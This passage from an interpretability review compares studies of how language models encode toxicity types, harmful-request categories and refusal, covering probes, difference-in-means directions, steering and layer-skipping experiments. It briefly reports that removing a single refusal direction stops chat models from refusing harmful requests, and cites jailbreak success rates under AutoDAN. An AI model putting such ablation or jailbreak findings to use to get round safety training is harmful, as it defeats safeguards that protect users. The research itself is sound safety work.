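In *Aligned Probing*, Waldis and colleagues trained separate probes for six types of toxicity at every layer of 22 models much newer than GPT-2. Twelve are the pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the OLMo, Llama and Mistral families. The rest are six earlier OLMo checkpoints, the multilingual model Aya-23, and versions of Llama and Aya-23 that other researchers had trained to be less toxic.

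The models wrote 25 continuations for each of about 22,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective scored the prompts and continuations on six attributes. The probes therefore learn to predict another model's scores, including its mistakes, rather than human labels.

### How the six scores overlap

In these prompts, only the scores for general toxicity, profanity and insult correlate strongly with one another, but the pattern depends on the texts. Social Media Lab's *Toxicity Analysis of a Twitter Thread* covers 298,172 replies to Donald Trump's October 2020 tweet about testing positive for COVID-19. In those replies, identity attack is also in the strongly correlated group (0.7 or higher), and threat and sexually explicit correlate with the other attributes at 0.3 to 0.7. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers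 can compare these correlations across more kinds of text after the service closes.

Because the scores overlap, a probe can predict one type of toxicity without detecting anything specific to that type. For example, if insult and general toxicity scores correlate at 0.8, a probe that perfectly recovered general toxicity and nothing else would predict insult scores with a correlation of 0.8. If threat scores correlate with general toxicity at only 0.2, the same probe would predict them badly, so success on threats is better evidence that the activations contain something specific to threats.

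The attributes also differ in how much they depend on single words. Waldis and colleagues scored each word of a prompt separately and defined the word sensitivity of an attribute as

ζ = (score of the highest-scoring word) − (score of the whole prompt)

For example, if a swearword scores 0.9 for profanity by itself but the prompt containing it scores 0.6, ζ is 0.3. If the highest-scoring word in "I know where you park, and I will be waiting tonight" scores 0.1 for threat but the whole sentence scores 0.5, ζ is −0.4. On average, ζ is positive for general toxicity, profanity and sexually explicit content, and around zero or negative for insult, identity attack and threat.

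A single word can raise the score even for attributes that depend on context. *Aligned Probing*'s example of a threatening prompt begins "If you want to kill", which could continue "time at the airport". Because the prompts are half-sentences, those with high threat scores may often mention violence without threatening anyone.

### Four ways to probe a model

Waldis and colleagues averaged each layer's activations over the prompt tokens and, separately, over the continuation tokens. They then trained linear probes to predict a Perspective score from one of these averages. The encoding strength is the correlation between the predicted and actual scores, so 1 means perfect prediction up to scale and 0 means no linear relationship. For each of the four set-ups, the table shows the highest strength at any layer, averaged over the six attributes and the six pre-trained models.

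| Set-up | Activations from | Score to predict | Highest average strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Prompt | Prompt's score | 0.83 |
| Forward | Continuation | Prompt's score | 0.73 |
| Output | Continuation | Continuation's score | 0.72 |
| Backward | Prompt | Highest score among the continuations | 0.67 |

The forward set-up tests whether activations still encode how toxic the prompt was while the model writes new text. They do, almost as strongly as they encode the toxicity of the new text itself. The forward strength exceeds 0.60 only after six layers, because attention has to carry the information over from the prompt.

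Probes trained on shuffled scores did much worse, which rules out that the probes merely fit noise but not that they recognise individual words.

Encoding strength peaks in the first third of the layers, then declines gradually. Probe results also vary more between training runs in later layers, with a standard deviation of 0.038 at layer 23 and 0.006 at layer 1. Waldis and colleagues contrast this pattern with the account of Lee and colleagues, who looked for toxicity in the upper layers by projecting vectors onto the vocabulary. The two findings are compatible, since a probe can detect a toxic prompt from early activations while later layers determine which toxic words the model writes.

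### Can one direction explain all six scores?

We can use the strengths to test roughly whether all six probes use one direction. After subtracting the average from each list of scores, the correlation between two lists is the cosine of the angle between them, so a strength of 0.83 corresponds to an angle of about 34 degrees between predicted and actual scores.

If all six probes used the same direction, their predictions would differ only in scale and offset. At the average strength of 0.83, each attribute's actual scores would then lie about 34 degrees from the same list of predictions. Any two attributes would be at most 68 degrees apart, so their scores would correlate at 0.38 or more. The six strengths vary, but given that average, the weakly correlated attributes would still correlate with the other three at 0.38 or more on average. Social Media Lab counts a correlation of 0.38 as moderate,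 whereas Waldis and colleagues call the actual correlations weak. The probes therefore probably use more than one direction.

This supports the claim about dimension from the earlier list of five, but only for what a probe can decode from the activations. Prompts about violence and prompts about sex contain different words, so any model that encodes words will have activations that distinguish them. The encoding strength is already similar at layer 1 and layer 23, and at layer 1 the average activation is still close to a summary of the prompt's vocabulary.

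The result also doesn't show whether the directions for different types of toxicity are orthogonal. In *Aligned Probing*, Waldis and colleagues don't compare the probes' weights across attributes, so they report no cosines like those of Cho and colleagues. Training one probe per score always produces six weight vectors, whatever the model's geometry, so the six vectors aren't evidence that the model has six separate directions.

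### Threats are harder to read than swearing

The models encode general toxicity more strongly than threats, and they generally encode attributes that depend on particular words more strongly than those that depend on context. The encoding of sexually explicit content peaks in lower layers, which probably represent individual words, while that of identity attacks peaks around layer 7. If toxicity were a single quantity and the six scores were equally good measurements of it, all six should peak at the same layer with the same strength.

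However, the scores are not equally good measurements. Threat scores average only 0.04 across the prompts, compared with 0.19 for general toxicity, and a correlation is lower when the actual scores vary little. Suppose a probe's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and are independent of the actual scores. If the actual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the encoding strength is

0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.89

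If their standard deviation is only 0.05, the strength falls to 0.45, even though the errors are the same size. So part of the gap between general toxicity and threat may come from how rare threats are rather than how models represent them. Rarity explains the difference in layers less well, because the actual scores are the same at every layer.

### What the models write

Waldis and colleagues also measured each attribute in the continuations. The table gives the expected maximum toxicity for the six pre-trained models. Prompts count as toxic if they score at least 0.5. The last column compares the results for toxic prompts with the second half of the original human sentence.

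| Attribute | Average prompt score | Word sensitivity | Toxic prompts | Other prompts | Difference from human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General toxicity | 0.19 | Positive | 0.67 | 0.38 | +0.35 |
| Profanity | 0.12 | Positive | 0.63 | 0.24 | +0.36 |
| Insult | 0.10 | Zero or negative | 0.57 | 0.27 | +0.29 |
| Sexually explicit | 0.08 | Positive | 0.67 | 0.20 | +0.28 |
| Identity attack | 0.06 | Zero or negative | 0.55 | 0.18 | +0.20 |
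| Threat | 0.04 | Zero or negative | 0.54 | 0.20 | +0.13 |

After toxic prompts, the three word-sensitive attributes score higher than the other three. Waldis and colleagues conclude that models amplify toxicity more than people do, especially when single words convey it. The comparison with people is unfair, though, because it uses the worst of 25 model continuations but only one human continuation. The worst of 25 human continuations would also score higher than a single one.

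They add that models reproduce the prompt's toxicity more closely for word-sensitive attributes. Among toxic prompts, the correlation between prompt and output scores is 0.34 for sexually explicit content, but it is barely higher for profanity (0.26) than for threat (0.25).

In the human sentences, the scores of the two halves are almost uncorrelated for general toxicity, profanity and insult, but correlate at 0.17 to 0.19 for the other three attributes. This could be a real difference between types, since a writer who starts with a threat may well continue with one, or it could come from how Gehman and colleagues selected sentences for the dataset. They selected by overall toxicity, and when a very toxic sentence has a mild first half, the second half must contain the toxic part. This lowers the correlation for general toxicity and for scores that closely follow it, but has less effect on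 threats.

Across the six attributes, stronger encoding correlates with more toxic output, with a correlation of 0.81 at the best layer in the input set-up. This is weak evidence because there are only six attributes and the best layer was chosen from many. Word sensitivity could also explain the correlation, since a swearword is easy both to detect in an average activation and to repeat.

Across models, the relation is the opposite. Models that encode the prompt's toxicity more strongly tend to write less toxic text, with a correlation of −0.89 in the forward set-up for toxic prompts. Much of this correlation probably reflects the difference between pre-trained and instruction-tuned models. Instruction tuning reduced the expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts from 0.62 to 0.33, while the six pre-trained models differ little from one another, at 0.58 to 0.63. Instruction tuning also strengthened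 the encoding of the prompt's toxicity and weakened that of the output's, mainly in upper layers, though the output encoding may be weaker partly because few toxic outputs remain to predict. The encoding of threats and insults changed more than that of word-sensitive attributes.

### Skipping one layer at a time

Waldis and colleagues skipped single layers of the pre-trained OLMo model to test whether encoding the prompt's toxicity causes a model to write less toxic text. They skipped layers 2 to 10, where toxicity is easiest to read. Skipping a layer raised the output's toxicity by 2.0 on average and by 6.2 at layer 7, presumably in percentage points, since the scores otherwise run from 0 to 1. Profanity rose by up to 16.0, while threats increased only slightly.

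Waldis and colleagues interpret this as evidence that information about toxic input helps models avoid toxic output, but skipping a whole layer is too imprecise to show that. It removes everything the layer would have added to the residual stream, including information about grammar and topic, but leaves whatever earlier layers had already added about toxicity. A model damaged in this way might swear more for reasons unrelated to recognising toxic prompts. A more direct test would remove only the directions that the probes use and compare the effect with that of removing random directions.

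The different effects on profanity and threats are more relevant to the question of separate types, because they show that one intervention can change one type of toxic output much more than another. They don't show selective control, because the intervention didn't use a direction for profanity, and threats had a lower score to begin with.

### Preference training weakens the encoding of more than toxicity

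Waldis and colleagues found that detoxifying models with preference training (DPO) lowered the expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts from 0.63 to 0.33 in Llama 2, from 0.63 to 0.29 in Llama 3 and from 0.37 to 0.18 in Aya-23. Encoding strength also fell substantially in all four set-ups, most of all in the upper layers.

Probes also became worse at predicting the number of words in the prompt, so DPO evidently made several properties of a text harder to read linearly from the activations, not just toxicity. The toxicity results are averages over the six attributes, so they don't show whether DPO affected threats and insults differently.

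*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found a more lasting signal in a model with 1 billion parameters, where toxic and harmless text remained linearly separable after DPO. Some forms of DPO made existing toxicity probes much less accurate because the separating directions had changed, but new probes trained after DPO again detected toxicity with high accuracy. This doesn't necessarily contradict the loss in the larger models, since a probe can still sort texts into toxic and harmless even if it predicts their exact scores less accurately. An insult probe trained before DPO may likewise miss insults afterwards even if the model still represents them.

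Other changes had less effect. Across four wordings of the instruction to continue a text, the toxicity of instruction-tuned models changed by as much as 0.09, but the input strength changed by only about 0.001. Storing each of OLMo's weights in four bits made little difference to its toxicity or to how strongly it encoded toxicity.

The encoding appears early in pre-training. OLMo's expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts, averaged over the attributes, was 0.50 after 5,000 steps, 0.57 after 100,000 steps and 0.58 in the finished model. By 100,000 steps, encoding strength was also close to its final value, and later training mainly made the results more consistent between probes.

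### Toxic training data makes toxicity easier to read

The checkpoints show when the encoding develops, but not how it depends on the training text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by varying how much of that text was toxic. They suspected that a model trained on filtered text has to represent toxicity along directions it also uses for more common features, so subtracting a toxicity direction would damage other abilities.

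They first tested the idea in a toy model, a transformer with four layers and only four numbers in each activation. Three generators produced its training data. Each generator cycles through the same four tokens in its own order, for example 1-2-3-4 or 1-3-2-4, and can start at any of them. This gives 12 different sequences, and Li and colleagues treated each sequence as a feature. They found a direction *v*ᵢ of length 1 for each feature by training probes, and defined its entanglement as

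*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all other features *j*

A feature at right angles to all others has an entanglement of 0, and one that shares its line with another feature has an entanglement of 1. Twelve directions in four dimensions cannot all be at right angles. For *N* features in *M* dimensions, at least one feature must have an entanglement of

√((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*)) = √(8/44) ≈ 0.43

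or more. In the trained models, the typical value was about 0.8. Subtracting one feature's direction then changes the most similar feature by 80% as much.

Li and colleagues then made one generator rarer than the other two and trained the model ten times on each mixture. The rare generator's features were more entangled than those of the other two, but this entanglement fell sharply towards the average as the generator's share of the data grew. The separation between two directions may therefore depend on how often their features appear in the training text.

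A more realistic test used OLMo models with 1 billion parameters, trained on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%. A probe was then trained on each attention head (one of the parallel units that move information between tokens) to classify 8,960 statements from ToxiGen as toxic or harmless. The probes were more accurate on average in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the model with none. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement was 0.67 to 1.18, apparently in percentage points. The average gain is small, but more heads reached high accuracy, which matters for steering methods that change only the heads with the most accurate probes.

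They also listed the 50 tokens closest to a toxicity probe in each model. About 11 were toxic in the model trained with 4chan text and about 6 in the other. The lists also contain many word fragments and names of groups, so the counts depend on which tokens one considers toxic.

These results show that toxicity became easier to read from the models, but they don't show that it became less entangled, because Li and colleagues didn't compare OLMo's toxicity direction with directions for other features. They measured entanglement only in the toy model. The models with more 4chan text also trained on more text overall, up to 25.7 billion tokens instead of 20.1 billion, which could account for some of the improvement.

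The steering results fit the idea of less entanglement better. Without steering, the model trained with 10% 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained with none, scoring 49.5 against 41.4 out of 100 on ToxiGen prompts. Weak steering of 30 heads reduced these scores to 16.3 and 36.3. The steered models were almost equally good at predicting ordinary text, with losses of 2.65 and 2.63, so the 10% model's lower toxicity didn't come from much greater damage to the model. Beyond 10%, more 4chan text made the steered models more toxic again.

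All of these experiments use a single toxic/harmless label, so they don't test whether more toxic training text would also separate insults from threats. If the toy result carries over, the rarest types should be the most entangled. Cho and colleagues' threat probe had the lowest cosines with the other toxicity probes, which seems to contradict this. But a threat direction could be entangled with something non-toxic, such as news reports of violent crime, and the angles between toxicity probes would not show this.

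## Categories of harmful request in Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3

Researchers have compared many more categories in models much newer than GPT-2, but the categories are of harmful requests rather than toxic language. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained 55 probes on Llama 3.1 8B and found that nearly all of them point the same way. Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi (2026), in *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, followed seven categories through the training of OLMo 3 7B and found that their directions share a component but stay distinct.

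Hate speech is only one of many categories in both studies, and even a request for it may be politely worded. The results are therefore only partly about toxicity, and otherwise apply to it by analogy.

### Fifty-five probes that nearly coincide

Shah and colleagues took their harmful prompts from CategoricalHarmfulQA, which has 11 categories with five subcategories each. One category covers hate, harassment and violence, and its subcategories include racial hate, religious intolerance and cyberbullying. Other subcategories, such as tax planning and lobbying, have little to do with toxicity.

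For each subcategory, they trained a linear probe at every layer to distinguish 10 harmful prompts from 10 harmless ones. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions for language models, and served as the baseline for all 55 subcategories. Each probe read the output of its layer's attention part at all tokens.

On held-out data, the probes were 90% accurate on average and at least 84% accurate for every subcategory and layer. The test set was a tenth of the data, which is only two prompts per probe. Scoring two whole prompts could only give accuracies of 0%, 50% or 100%, so accuracy was presumably measured over individual tokens. If tokens from the same prompt were in both the training and the test set, some of the accuracy may come from features specific to that prompt.

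The 55 weight vectors have an effective rank of 1 at 95% of the squared length in every layer but the second-to-last. Setting the top component's share in the shared-component model, *c* + (1 − *c*)/*K*, to 0.95 for 55 directions gives the cosine between any two of them:

*c* = (0.95 − 1/55) / (1 − 1/55) ≈ 0.949

The probes for racial hate and tax planning would then be only about 18 degrees apart, a cosine of about 0.95, compared with an average cosine of 0.36 between Cho and colleagues' five toxicity probes. The component the two probes share would be more than four times as long as the component specific to each.

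Shah and colleagues also tested whether the specific components contain information about the categories, and found none. They clustered the weight vectors and compared the clusters with the 11 categories using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The index averaged 0.0003 across layers and never exceeded 0.072. A long shared component can't explain this, because it cancels out when a clustering method measures the distances between vectors. The racial-hate probe was apparently no closer to the religious-intolerance probe than to the tax-planning probe.

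Ten prompts per subcategory may be too few to reveal such groups. *From Stories to Features* (2026) describes a suitable check for 1,036 other concepts. It builds each concept's direction twice, from separate halves of 500 stories per side, and compares how much the two directions differ with the distance to the nearest other concept. That distance was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise for every concept in three models. The same check on 10 prompts would have five in each half.

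### Harmfulness or the difference between two datasets

Small samples don't explain why the probes are so similar. Independent errors in the 55 sets of harmful prompts make the directions less alike. Using the same harmless set for every probe makes them more alike, but sampling error alone would then produce cosines of only about 0.5 between differences in means, so a cosine of 0.95 must have a more systematic cause. If every probe started training from the same random weights, whatever remained of those weights would also be shared by all the probes.

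The systematic difference could be harmfulness or style. CategoricalHarmfulQA consists of questions, while Alpaca consists largely of instructions. Even punctuation can be enough to tell two datasets apart. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compared Alpaca with AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions. Every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt did, so a classifier using only the final punctuation reached an AUC above 0.99.

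Using a separate baseline for each direction shows how much of the similarity comes from shared data. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) measured directions for emotions in a speech model, first with the same ten speakers for every direction and then with different speakers for each. About a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from the shared speakers. Another option is to leave out the harmless prompts and compare two categories directly. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a classifier that did this with two kinds of prompt in Gemma 2 9B and separated them perfectly. Similarly, a probe trained to tell racial hate from tax planning could not rely on what distinguishes both from Alpaca.

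The words that activate the probes also suggest that the probes detect something other than harm. Shah and colleagues ran five of the probes on 300 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and listed the ten highest-scoring words for each. The list for racial hate at layer 19 includes "quantify", "wants", "better" and "terrorism", but no insults or slurs. The lists for weapons at layer 16 and data theft at layer 19 share nine of their ten words, including "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman". These look more like words from news reports than signs of a particular harm.

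The probes also did much worse on new data. Shah and colleagues combined all 55 probes, counting a prompt as harmful if any probe flagged it, and tested them on 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench and 100 school maths problems. Average accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.65, against 0.50 for guessing. In the early and late layers, most errors were harmful prompts that none of the probes flagged. If the probes had learned 55 different kinds of harm, most of these prompts should have triggered at least one of them.

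### Removing the main direction

Shah and colleagues tested whether one direction contains all the information about a subcategory by removing each probe's weight vector from the activations and training a new probe on the rest. The new probes were still 87% accurate on average, with an AUC of about 0.96. They infer that a subcategory's representation may be more complex than a single direction.

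However, the new probes could have succeeded even if the activations differed along only one direction. On the sheet of paper, a probe with weights (0, 1) can separate insults centred at (4, 2) from neutral comments centred at (1, 1). Removing the probe's direction sets the second number to 0, which moves the centres to (4, 0) and (1, 0), so the clusters are still easy to separate. Removing the difference in means, (3, 1), would move both centres to the same point. Also, 20 short prompts probably contain only a few hundred tokens. A probe could fit any labels to that many tokens in 4,096 dimensions, and removing one dimension hardly changes this.

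Llorente-Saguer found a much larger effect from removing the difference in means. In four small instruction-tuned models, the average AUC of newly fitted directions fell from about 0.98 to 0.60 when the activations were the maximum over all tokens, but only to 0.78 when they came from the last token of the formatted prompt. Most of the signal for harmful requests in general therefore seems to lie along one direction, at least for a given way of reading the activations.

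Shah and colleagues also removed directions while Llama answered 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench. A safety classifier judged 89 of the unmodified model's responses to be safe. The number rose to 91 whether they removed all 55 directions or only the main one. They interpret this agreement as support for a single dominant direction. But a difference of two responses could easily be chance, and two interventions with almost no effect would agree whatever the rank of the subspace. If Llama used these directions to recognise harmful requests, removing them should have made its responses less safe.

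Subtracting a large multiple of the main direction worked better. At the best setting, all 100 responses were safe. The success rate of AutoDAN, an automated method for getting around a model's safety training, fell from 94% to 50% in Llama but stayed at 100% in Qwen2 7B. Subtracting one direction can therefore reduce harmful answers in Llama, but the experiment didn't steer with the directions of individual subcategories, so it doesn't show whether subtracting the racial-hate direction would reduce hate speech more than it would reduce tax advice.

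### Seven categories during the training of OLMo 3

Pace and colleagues used seven categories from the BeaverTails dataset: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. They had 1,000 training prompts per category, so sampling errors should be much smaller than with 10. They ran the prompts through 39 checkpoints (saved versions of the model), from its random starting weights to the finished chat model.

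The direction for each category is the difference between the mean residual-stream activations at layer 15 on its prompts and on Alpaca prompts. The researchers also pooled equal numbers of prompts from all seven categories to get a direction for general harm. They chose layer 15 because, in the finished model, this general direction separated harmful from harmless prompts best at that layer.

All seven directions partly overlap with the general harm direction, but they don't merge into one. Violence and non-violent crime are closest to it, usually along with the financial and drug categories, and these four are also fairly close to one another in the pairwise comparison. Discrimination is further from general harm, followed by hate speech and then privacy. This order appears within the first few thousand training steps and changes little until supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns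 from example answers. Hate speech and privacy then move somewhat closer to general harm but remain distinct.

A category's distance from general harm depends partly on which categories are included. Suppose the four directions in the cluster were all (1, 0) and the other three were all (0, 1). The average would be (4/7, 3/7), which has a cosine of 0.8 with the first group and 0.6 with the second. Hate speech would then seem further from general harm only because more of the categories concern crime and violence. With four types of toxic language and three types of crime, the crime categories would be further away.

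A pooled direction also resembles its parts automatically. For *K* equally long directions with a cosine of *c* between any two, the cosine between each direction and their average is

√(*c* + (1 − *c*)/*K*)

Even if the seven category directions were at right angles to each other, each would have a cosine of √(1/7), or about 0.38, with the general harm direction. A positive cosine with the general direction is therefore not evidence that the categories share a component, but the cosines between pairs of categories can be.

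### High scores in an untrained network

Pace and colleagues found that their directions separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of about 0.9 even when the model was near random initialisation. The arrangement of the seven categories was also partly visible at step 0, although it changed considerably over the next 100,000 steps.

Word overlap can produce both effects without any understanding of violence. An untrained model assigns a random vector to every token, and the residual stream carries these vectors forward. If "kill" occurs in many violent prompts but in no Alpaca prompt, the difference in means contains a multiple of the random vector for "kill", and a new prompt with the same word gets a high score. The random vectors of other words are nearly at right angles to this one, so they hardly affect the score.

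The same mechanism can create a shared component. Suppose all the harmful prompts begin with "How do I", the Alpaca prompts don't, and each category has its own typical words. If the opening and each category's typical words contribute equally long vectors, all at right angles to one another, the directions for any two categories have a cosine of 0.5, even in an untrained model. Someone who saw only the cosines might conclude that the model represents general harm plus a component for each category.

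To reduce word overlap, Pace and colleagues had a language model reword the test prompts using different vocabulary. For some categories, the AUC at early checkpoints fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy, it stayed close to its maximum even at initialisation, so the rewording had not removed all the cues. Privacy is also the category furthest from general harm, and part of that distance may come from such cues. From supervised fine-tuning onwards, the AUC was high on the reworded prompts too, which suggests the later directions depend on more than vocabulary.

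Two further checks show that a high AUC means little by itself. The direction from the untrained model separated harmful from harmless prompts poorly at other early checkpoints but well at late ones. When the researchers assigned the harmful and harmless labels at random 20 times, the average AUC was 0.51, as expected, but individual runs varied widely at late checkpoints, and some random directions got high scores by chance.

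Steering distinguished the checkpoints better. Directions from the earliest ones mostly made the finished model's output incoherent. Directions from about step 100,000 onwards changed its refusal rate more predictably, though refusing a request is not the same as recognising harm. Word overlap is therefore enough to classify requests at initialisation, but not to control the model usefully.

### Why probes for malicious input fail on new datasets

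The suspicion about superficial cues comes from *False Sense of Security* by Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025). They trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts in seven models, including the Llama 3.1 8B model that Shah and colleagues used. The Llama probes were more than 99% accurate on test prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts. But a Llama probe trained on Alpaca and harmful questions from BeaverTails detected only 29% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 42% of those in AdvBench.

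A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was nearly as accurate as the probes on familiar datasets, usually scoring above 95%. Probes on Llama's first layer, where activations still mostly reflect individual words, reached 98%. These results show that word and phrase cues are enough to classify these datasets accurately, but they don't prove that probes on later layers used the same cues.

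Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts but keep their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A Llama 3.1 8B probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca labeled 79% of the cleaned AdvBench prompts as harmful, an accuracy of only 21%. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, accuracy rose to 96%. The probe had apparently learned how AdvBench prompts are worded. Individual words also affected probes, which labeled 40% to 80% of harmless prompts like "How to kill a Python process" as harmful.

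Wang and colleagues conclude that probing itself leads to superficial patterns. It seems safer to conclude only that probes learn such patterns from this training data, which never included a harmless prompt with the same wording as a harmful one. The probes therefore had no examples from which to learn the difference between a bomb and bread. The models could distinguish the two kinds of prompt, since Llama classified more than 99% of them correctly when asked directly.

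The OLMo results support this narrower reading. Pace and colleagues tested their directions on the original harmful prompts and the cleaned versions from Wang and colleagues. The AUC was near chance in the untrained model and rose during training, as expected if the model gradually learned what the prompts meant. With the rephrased versions, the AUC was again high early in training, because the harmful and harmless prompts once more differed in structure.

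More varied training data also help. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) trained probes on 12 of 13 datasets and tested each one on the remaining dataset. In Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.81 for HarmBench and 0.98 for AdvBench. AUC is also a less strict measure than accuracy, because a probe can rank most prompts correctly and still miss nearly all the harmful ones if its threshold doesn't suit the new dataset. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the probe tested on HarmBench detected only 24% of the HarmBench prompts.

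### Matched prompts for the same categories

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) later used the 11 categories of Shah and colleagues with a better baseline in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*. They wrote harmless prompts that match the harmful ones in topic and sentence form, such as a plan for growing tomatoes indoors to match one for growing illegal cannabis indoors. They used 100 pairs for each category and another 100 from all categories together, and calculated the differences in means for Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

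They then split each category's direction *v* into a part along the general harm direction *g* and a remainder:

*r* = *v* − (*v* · *g*) *g* / |*g*|²

The remainder *r* is at right angles to *g* by construction, so the right angle is not a finding. To test whether *r* affects the models' behavior, Park, Jeong and colleagues borrowed a task from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They asked each model whether a harmless instruction could cause harm, added *r* to the activations for the instruction, and counted how often the answer changed to yes.

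The remainders for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models. In Qwen, the hate remainder raised the share of yes answers by 60.6 percentage points. Several other remainders had little effect. The 11 categories ranked similarly across models, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.97, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the differences between them.

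This result is the most relevant one here because these two categories are the closest to toxic language. It fits with OLMo, where hate speech is further from general harm than crime is. In both cases the general direction comes mainly from other kinds of harm, so it may miss much of what makes hate speech harmful. But distance alone isn't enough for a large effect, since the remainder for privacy had only a small one. The matched pairs still differ in a few words, such as "subhuman", so the remainder for hate may partly represent those words.

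Park, Jeong and colleagues also added remainders at a single layer and measured the activations in later layers. Most of the remainders moved the later activations towards the general harm direction more than random directions orthogonal to *g* did. Two directions can therefore be orthogonal at one layer without being independent in the rest of the model.

### Why the two descriptions differ

The results for Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 come from quite different measurements.

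| | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of categories | 55 | 7 |
| Harmful training prompts per category | 10 | 1,000 |
| Activations | Attention output, every layer | Residual stream, layer 15 |
| Direction | Probe weights | Difference in means |
| Main measure | Effective rank at 95% | Cosine for each pair |
| Description | Almost one direction | Shared component, distinct categories |

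Effective rank can change abruptly when cosines change only slightly. In the shared-component model, 55 directions with a cosine of 0.95 have an effective rank of 1. With a cosine of 0.90, the top component accounts for about 90% of the squared length and each of the others adds less than 0.2%, so it takes 28 components to reach 95%, and the effective rank is 28. In a pairwise comparison, the directions within either set would look very similar but not identical.

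The result also depends on whether the direction is a difference in means or a probe. A difference in means includes a category's topic, so if privacy prompts mention addresses and passwords, the privacy direction will reflect this. A probe only has to separate the two sets. If one cue, such as the form of a question, is enough to do this for all 55 subcategories, the probes can all be based on that cue and not on the topics. The probes can therefore be nearly identical even if the activations differ clearly between categories.

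Even within one model, the angles depend on which tokens' activations researchers use. Llorente-Saguer calculated harm directions from the maximum activations over a prompt's tokens and from the last token's activations, using the same layer and the same formatted prompts. The two directions were about 73 degrees apart on average, but each still detected harmful prompts well when applied to the activations used to calculate the other.

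David and Fomin found an even larger effect in Gemma 4 12B. They calculated a separate direction for each source of malicious prompts, and the average cosine between these directions was 0.18. When they added a short instruction to classify the prompt and read the activations at the end of that instruction, the average cosine rose to 0.90. The same malicious prompts in the same model therefore seemed to have nearly separate directions under the first method and almost a single direction under the second.

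## Refusal directions: distinct geometry, similar effects

The dispute over one direction or several has a close parallel in research on refusal, where a chat model declines a request. Refusal is the best-studied comparison, though it is not a type of toxic language, because researchers have tested both views by changing the activations and counting how often the model refuses. Refusals are also easier to count than toxicity is to score. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared an automatic classifier with three human raters. When the raters agreed on whether a reply was a refusal, the classifier matched them 96% of the time.

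In 2024, Andy Arditi and co-authors reported that a single direction in the residual stream controls whether a chat model refuses. Removing this direction from the model's activations stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones too.

### Eleven categories of request

The 2024 work treated all harmful requests as one class, whereas Joad and colleagues compared 11 categories from four datasets. Six concern harms such as hate speech, help with crimes or unqualified medical advice. Four contain requests that a model can't properly answer, for example because they are incomplete or treat the model as a person with a body. The last comes from XSTest, which contrasts unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound similar.

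In Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B Chat, they took the average activation just before the model's reply on 32 prompts of each category and subtracted the average on 32 harmless prompts. They scaled each resulting direction to length 1 and steered the model by adding a multiple of it. The table gives results for Gemma with multiples of 30 and 100. The last column describes the most common reason for refusal in the steered model's replies to harmful requests.

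| Category behind the direction | Cosine with hate speech | Harmless prompts refused at 30 | Harmless prompts refused at 100 | Main reason for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 1 | 65% | 100% | Unsafe or unethical |
| Help with crimes | 0.92 | 66% | 100% | Unsafe or unethical |
| Harmful requests (CoCoNot) | 0.88 | 56% | 100% | Unsafe or unethical |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.86 | 60% | 100% | Unsafe or unethical |
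| Unqualified advice | 0.75 | 82% | 100% | Unsafe or unethical |
| Harmful requests (WildGuardMix) | 0.70 | 59% | 100% | Unsafe or unethical |
| XSTest | 0.61 | 65% | 100% | Unsafe or unethical |
| No determinate answer | 0.56 | 40% | 93% | Beyond the model's abilities |
| Unsupported task | 0.50 | 38% | 97% | Beyond the model's abilities |
| Model treated as a person | 0.42 | 38% | 97% | Beyond the model's abilities |
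| Incomplete request | 0.42 | 38% | 94% | Request unclear |

The 55 cosines between pairs of category directions range from −0.06 to 0.92 and average 0.55. Sampling noise doesn't explain the low ones. When Joad and colleagues calculated a refusal direction from almost 20,000 prompts, directions from samples of 32 prompts per side had an average cosine of 0.96 with it.

However, some of the distance between directions probably comes from the datasets. The two general collections of harmful requests should have similar directions, but their cosine is only 0.66. The CoCoNot collection has an average cosine of 0.64 with the four categories of unanswerable request, which also come from CoCoNot, while the WildGuardMix collection averages only 0.24 with them. Both collections use the same pool of harmless prompts, so the difference more likely comes from how each dataset words or selects its requests.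 Subject matter is a less likely cause, because most subjects occur in many of the categories, and politics and law occur in all 11.

### The same trade-off at different strengths

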